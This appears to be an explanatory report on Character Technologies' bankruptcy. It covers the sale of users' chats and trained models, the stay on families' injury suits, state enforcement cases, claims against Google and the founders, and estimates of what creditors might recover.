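Character Technologies could fix this problem by sorting chats according to how old the user was when writing them. It has the birthdates that users entered and, presumably, the date of each message. For users who lied about their age, it would still have to rely on estimates. To be cautious, it could exclude every chat from any account that the software flags, even if some adults lose their history.

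#### What happens to the excluded chats

Any chats that are not sold will need a custodian. Character Technologies may have to keep some of them as evidence, but a closing company with a handful of employees is poorly suited to store the private conversations of more than a million children.

Shannon could order the company to hand the excluded data to an independent custodian, who would keep what the lawsuits require and delete the rest by a fixed date. The estate would have to pay for this. The 2 December announcement includes no plan for the excluded data, so the ombudsman and the states have good reason to ask for one at the hearing.

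#### What would bind the new owner

Saubestre told Smalley that the buyer would be bound by the existing privacy policy but could change its practices if users agreed, perhaps in return for some incentive. The states say that the contract contained no such duty, but the buyer could be bound even without one. The FTC has long taken the view that a company may not apply a weaker policy to data it already holds without people's agreement, and it could apply that view to a buyer. However, the FTC would have to discover a violation and bring a case, and by then someone might already have copied or sold the chats.

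A condition in the sale order would be much stronger. The buyer would know about it before taking over the data, and the court could punish a violation as contempt. The company announced a general commitment to privacy on the buyer's behalf, but it is too vague to serve as that condition because it doesn't cover resale or deletion.

Even a strict duty to follow the current policy would not be enough, because Octave could still use the chats for training and later sell them with the app. The policy allowed a transfer when the company changed hands, and the company's training disclosure acknowledges that it trains models on users' interactions. TTAM's commitment on later sales in the 23andMe case would be a better template, which Shannon could combine with a lasting right to delete and a limit on training.

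Users can also delete their accounts before the sale closes. By June 2025, about 1.9 million 23andMe customers, or 15%, had asked the company to delete their data. But relying on deletion favours people who follow the news, and some users may have lost their passwords or forgotten their accounts.

#### Models trained on the chats

It is hard to tell how much of the excluded chats the AI models still contain. Training normally makes small changes to a model's weights rather than storing each chat as a file, and most individual messages leave no trace that anyone could find. But a model can memorise some passages, especially if they appear many times, and researchers have recovered memorised names and contact details from language models. Jones points out that European data protection authorities have warned about this risk.

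Jones's stronger argument is that if Character Technologies had no right to use certain chats, it should not be able to sell a product that it improved with them, even if nobody can extract a single sentence of those chats from it. The states asked Shannon on 20 November to exclude models trained on specific categories of sensitive data. They cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy such models. In 2022, for instance, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models or algorithms built with personal information collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's programme. An earlier order against the photo app Everalbum covered models built with users' biometric data.

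These cases show that the remedy is possible, but they are weaker as precedents for a bankruptcy sale because the companies accepted the orders to settle government accusations. Nobody has proved that Character Technologies used chats illegally, and Jones himself writes only that it "may" have. Section 363(b)(1) also applies to personally identifiable information, and model weights probably do not count unless someone can extract such information from them. The states would have to rely on other laws or on Shannon's general power to refuse a sale.

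Excluding the models could also hurt creditors, because an app without a working model is worth less. The loss might be limited, because since 2024 the company has built on open-weight models from other developers. A buyer could download those again and repeat only the cheaper final stage of training, without the disputed chats. The buyer would need skilled staff for this, and most of Character Technologies' staff have accepted jobs at Disney.

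The states say the company told its proposed buyer that it had recorded where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are as good as the company claimed, an expert could determine which models used minors' chats. Shannon could then exclude those models or set a deadline for the buyer to replace them. If the records are poor, the company cannot show that it had permission to use the chats, which strengthens the states' case for excluding the models.

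## What the bankruptcy does to the families' and states' cases

The bankruptcy halted private lawsuits against Character Technologies on 12 October 2026. The states can continue their cases, and Google and the founders got no automatic protection. A family with a claim against the company now has to file it in Delaware and share the company's remaining money with its other creditors.

### The stay on private lawsuits

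The automatic stay takes effect on filing, without a judge's order. Nobody may then start or continue a private suit over what the company did earlier, collect on a judgment or seize its property. The stay also stops cases that the company was trying to end. In May 2026, for example, a New York court paused a suit by voice actors against the AI company Lovo because Lovo had gone bankrupt, less than three weeks before a hearing on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

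On 13 October, Character Technologies asked the court to restate the stay in an order addressed to people around the world, Rijo reports. A company can show such an order to foreign suppliers and plaintiffs who don't know US law, though the order creates no new rights. No ruling on the request is publicly known, nor is any family's request to lift the stay.

A judge can lift the stay for good cause. Delaware judges weigh the burden on the bankrupt company against the plaintiff's hardship in waiting, and consider whether the plaintiff has some chance of winning. They sometimes let a plaintiff go to trial on the condition that insurance alone pays any award. This costs the other creditors little if the insurer also pays for the defence.

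If a family's deadline to sue the company passes during the stay, federal law gives them at least 30 days after the stay ends to file. This extension does not apply to suits against Google or the founders.

### Filing a claim

To share in the estate, a family files a proof of claim, a short form stating how much the company owes and why. The company must also file a list of its debts. *Creditor's Rights Toolkit* (2025), a guide by the law firm Troutman, explains that creditors must file a claim on time if the company lists their debt as disputed or without a fixed amount. Injury claims usually fit both descriptions.

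In Chapter 11, the court sets the deadline for filing claims, called the bar date, according to Chambers' *Insolvency 2025*. No bar date for private creditors is publicly known. Government bodies get at least 180 days from the bankruptcy filing, which gives the states until about 10 April 2027.

A creditor who misses the bar date usually gets nothing from the estate unless the judge accepts the excuse. This is a particular danger for children because many states give minors extra time to sue, often until some years after they turn 18, and a bar date can cut that short. Before the bankruptcy, Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI & Google Lawsuit Cases and Settlement Status*, a web page by a law firm seeking clients, told families that they still had time to act. That may still be true for claims against Google, but claims against the company could expire within months.

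The company can easily notify families who have already sued. Parents who have never contacted it are much harder to reach, and some may not know that their child used the app. The law lets a bankrupt company inform such unknown creditors by public notice. Character Technologies says that even emailing all 163 million users would cost too much. But it keeps risk scores for users it has flagged, some of whom may well have injury claims, and it could write to that much smaller group.

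Bankruptcy claims are normally public, which may deter a family from describing a child's suicide attempt. The company has asked to keep individuals' names and addresses out of the public record, and families can ask the judge to seal medical details.

### Who decides what an injury claim is worth

A bankruptcy judge normally decides disputed claims, but Congress made an exception for personal injury and wrongful death. Families keep their right to a trial in a federal district court, with a jury if the law would otherwise give them one. The district court in Delaware decides whether to hold the trial there or where the claim arose, so a Florida family might still get a Florida jury.

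Trials could delay payments to everyone for years, so the law also lets courts estimate disputed claims. Judge Brendan Shannon may estimate an injury claim for a reorganisation plan, but not to set what the family will receive. If a family claimed $20 million and the company said it owed nothing, Shannon could estimate the claim at $3 million. The family would then vote on the plan as a $3 million creditor, but could still ask a jury for the full $20 million.

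The estate and the families would probably settle most claims. Until then, the estate would have to hold back enough money to pay the disputed claims, which would delay part of the payments to other creditors.

### Have the families received their settlement money?

The January 2026 settlements probably covered all the best-known family suits. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that families filed three federal suits on one day in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. Megan Garcia's case and the Texas suit bring the total to five, and the parties agreed to settle five cases.

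Other families have no share in those agreements. The suits were individual cases, with no class action or common fund, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. At least one other child may have a claim, since the minor known as A.D. filed a statement in the bankruptcy.

It is not publicly known whether the company had paid its part of the settlements in full before it filed. The terms are secret, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Insurers had sent the company money for settlements, which suggests that at least some payments were under way. But settlements with minors often need a judge's approval, and some are paid in instalments, so part of the money could still have been outstanding nine months later.

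If the company still owes a family money under a settlement, the family has an unsecured claim for the agreed amount. It no longer has to prove what caused the injury, but it is paid the same percentage of its claim as a supplier would be. The family could argue that any insurance money the company was holding for it never belonged to the estate. Google still has to pay whatever it promised.

Families who were paid shortly before the bankruptcy face a smaller risk, that they might have to return the money. To keep some creditors from ending up better off than the rest, an estate can sometimes recover payments that an insolvent company made to them in the 90 days before filing, a period that began here on 14 July. Payments that came from an insurer are usually safe, and the estate would probably be reluctant to sue bereaved parents.

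### Why the states can continue

The stay has an exception for governments enforcing laws on public safety, health or consumer protection. Without this exception, a company could escape such laws by filing for bankruptcy. A state can start or continue a case, get a court order against harmful conduct and enforce it. The state can also ask the court to set a fine, but it cannot collect the fine outside the bankruptcy.

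To decide whether the exception applies, courts ask whether the government is mainly protecting the public or its own finances, and whether it is enforcing public policy or settling a private dispute. A state suing over an unpaid loan would fail these tests. The federal appeals court for Delaware took a broad view of the exception in 1984, when it let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt mining company to repair its land. The repairs would cost money, but the state was trying to prevent harm rather than collect a debt.

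| Case | Against Character Technologies | Against others |
|---|---|---|
| The five settled family suits | The stay blocks collection of any unpaid amount | Google and the founders must still keep their part of the agreements |
| Other family suits, including future ones | The stay blocks them; families must file a claim in Delaware | Can continue or begin |
| Kentucky's suit | Can continue, but the state cannot collect penalties or profits outside the bankruptcy | Can continue against both founders, including collection |
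| Pennsylvania's suit | Can continue, because the state wants a court order | No other defendants known |
| Investigations by other states and the Federal Trade Commission | Can continue and lead to new suits | Can continue |

Kentucky's case, filed in Franklin Circuit Court (Kentucky Attorney General, 2026), fits the exception well. Kentucky also seeks penalties and profits, which the company could raise as an objection, but a demand for money does not by itself make a consumer protection case a private one. Pennsylvania's case fits even more clearly because the state seeks to stop chatbots from posing as doctors, and its medical licensing law exists to protect patients. No ruling on how the stay affects either case is publicly known.

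The states may achieve little by winning, because an order against Character Technologies will be useless once the company stops running the app. They would probably need a new case against the new owner, based on what the app does after the sale. They may therefore get more from conditions in the sale order than from their current suits. Kentucky has a further reason to continue, since it can collect from the founders if it wins against them.

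### Google, the founders and the insurers

The stay protects the bankrupt company and its property, but normally not the other defendants. A family can therefore sue Google or the founders while its claim against the company is on hold in Delaware. But plaintiffs are often unsure which claims a stay covers. In July 2026, for example, families whose daughters died in the flood at Camp Mystic in Texas asked a bankruptcy judge whether the camp's bankruptcy affected their claims against individual defendants (Casady, 2026, *‘Heaven’s 27’ Families Seek Clarity from Bankruptcy Court*).

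Courts sometimes extend the stay to others if a suit against them would in effect be a suit against the bankrupt company. In October 2025, a New York court protected an asbestos company's insurers and one of its co-defendants, General Dynamics, and the claimants appealed (ElevenFlo). A bankruptcy trustee can also ask for a separate order, as the trustee for the financial company Aspiration Partners did in Delaware in April 2026. The trustee argued that a fraud suit against a co-founder and others could drain money that belonged to all creditors (Law360, *CTN Holdings, Inc.*).

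Google or the founders could make a similar argument if Character Technologies had promised to cover their legal costs. Companies often promise this to their directors, so the founders may well have such an agreement. But the appeals court for Delaware has been reluctant to let bankruptcy courts interfere in suits against outsiders who would need another lawsuit to establish their right to reimbursement. In bankruptcy, a co-defendant also generally cannot claim reimbursement for something it has not yet paid, so Google could not reduce the families' share merely because it might lose a case later.

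#### Can they pay?

Google could easily pay any plausible award, but proving it liable is difficult. Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia to pursue her theories against Google without deciding whether they were true. Those theories are weaker for children harmed after August 2024, when the founders left and the company began moving to other developers' models. A child harmed in 2026 may have no good case against Google or the founders, and could depend almost entirely on the bankruptcy estate and its insurance.

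Noam Shazeer could probably pay a large award from what he made in the Google deal, but it is unclear whether Daniel De Freitas could. Both could contest the jurisdiction of courts in other states, as they did in Florida.

Even a successful suit against Google might not fully compensate a family. In Florida and Colorado, a defendant in a negligence case generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury awarded $10 million and blamed Character Technologies for 70% of the harm, Google would owe at most $3 million. The family would have to seek the other $7 million from Character Technologies' bankruptcy estate or the company's insurers.

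Bankruptcy does not normally release an insurer from its duty to pay. But the company's insurance policies are not public, and they may have low limits or exclude some claims. In some policies, defence costs reduce the money available for victims. Technology companies often buy insurance that covers only claims made while the policy is in force. If Character Technologies closes without paying for an extension, children who come forward later may have no insurance to claim on.

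### What the Purdue decision prevents

In June 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue but was not itself bankrupt, had offered up to $6 billion in exchange for protection from opioid lawsuits. The plan would have ended claims against the family even by people who had not agreed to it. The court held, five to four, that bankruptcy law does not allow a Chapter 11 plan to do this.

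Character Technologies therefore cannot use a bankruptcy plan to permanently protect Google or the founders from lawsuits by families who do not consent. Google could still contribute to a fund for families who agree to drop their claims. The Supreme Court did not define consent, and bankruptcy judges disagree on whether a creditor who ignores a notice has consented.

The decision also does not rule out a temporary pause. Less than two weeks later, a bankruptcy judge froze lawsuits against the Sacklers for 60 days so the parties could negotiate a new deal, according to Seward & Kissel's *What's News* (2024).

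Purdue may also matter for the injunction Disney wants, although the Supreme Court was ruling on a reorganisation plan and Disney is asking for protection as a buyer. If the injunction only stops families from suing Disney over what Character Technologies did, it resembles the usual protection in a bankruptcy sale. If it also covers Disney's own conduct, such as an alleged plan to take the staff at the creditors' expense, it looks much more like the protection the Supreme Court refused the Sacklers.

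### Suing the new owner

Outside bankruptcy, a buyer of assets normally inherits the seller's lawsuits only if it agreed to do so, if the purchase was really a merger or a fraud, or if the buyer is the old company under a new name. In California and Pennsylvania, a company that buys a manufacturer's business and continues the same product line can also be liable for defective products the old manufacturer sold.

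This exception could have made Smirks and Pangs liable for earlier injuries, because the buyer plans to keep the same app running and Conway has treated parts of that app as a product. The free-and-clear order it wants would largely remove this risk. If Shannon grants the order, families with earlier injuries will normally have to seek payment from the sale money instead of from the new owner.

Families who never heard about the sale may still be able to sue the buyer despite such an order. In 2009, a new General Motors bought the old company's business out of bankruptcy, free of most old claims. A federal appeals court in New York later let some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company, because the old one had known about the defect and had not properly told them about the sale. That ruling does not bind Delaware courts, but a family could argue that a blog post was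 inadequate notice if the company knew its chatbot had harmed their child.

Some harm may also appear only after the sale. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in 2010 that a bankruptcy claim can arise when a person is exposed to a harmful product, even if the illness comes years later. If courts applied this to chatbots, the sale might bar a teenager who used the app in 2025 and became ill in 2027 from suing the new owner. The teenager could again argue that the notice was inadequate.

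### How much could creditors recover?

The following calculation is an illustration, because neither the total claims nor the final costs are public. It assumes that both sales close and that:

- The estate starts with $96.6 million, which is its cash on the filing date (including Disney's advance) plus the cash that the two buyers still have to pay.
- Running the app until 31 December costs $16 million more than it earns. This is about $6 million a month, less than the August loss because most of the staff have left.
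- Lawyers, bankers and the closing of the company cost $12 million.
- Debts that rank ahead of ordinary unsecured claims, together with payments to essential suppliers, come to $5 million.
- There is no secured lender, and no money comes in from insurers or lawsuits.

This leaves $63.6 million for unsecured creditors. The table divides that amount using two assumed totals for their claims. The lower total is the midpoint of the company's estimate of its debts, and the higher one assumes that families and others prove another $175 million in claims.

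| | Claims of $75 million | Claims of $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Paid per dollar owed | 85 cents | 25 cents |
| Paid on a $5 million injury claim | $4.2 million | $1.3 million |
| Effect of another $10 million in costs | 13 cents less per dollar | 4 cents less per dollar |

Character Technologies has asked to pay essential suppliers, which store its data and run the app, up to $2.5 million that it already owes them. These suppliers would otherwise share the losses with the families, but losing their services could destroy the app and possibly evidence that the families need.

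If claims total $75 million, chief executive Colin Adams's view that the auction was a success for all stakeholders would be fair for most creditors, who often recover far less in a bankruptcy. But a seriously injured child would lose three quarters of their award if claims total $250 million. The settled families' lawyers have made no publicly known statement about the bankruptcy.

State penalties could also reduce the families' share. Kentucky's consumer protection law allows up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, so 20,000 violations could add $40 million. If these penalties ranked equally with the claims in the table's smaller total, the payout would fall from 85 to 55 cents on the dollar. But under Chapter 7, such penalties and punitive damages are paid only after ordinary unsecured claims. A Chapter 11 plan can use a different order, but it must give every creditor who votes against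 it at least as much as Chapter 7 would. Families who insist on this rule would have a good chance of being paid before the states collect any penalties.

### A closed company keeps its debts

A company that survives Chapter 11 usually gets a discharge, which cancels most of its old debts, but a company that sells everything and closes does not get one. If Character Technologies shuts down as planned, families could in principle sue it again for whatever the estate has not paid, once the stay and any restrictions in a plan have ended.

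Without a discharge, the families and states could still sue the company after the bankruptcy, but they would gain little because the estate would already have distributed its money and someone else would own the app. Shareholders are not normally responsible for a company's debts. Suing would mainly help a family collect from the company's insurer, since insurers often do not have to pay until a court has found their customer liable.
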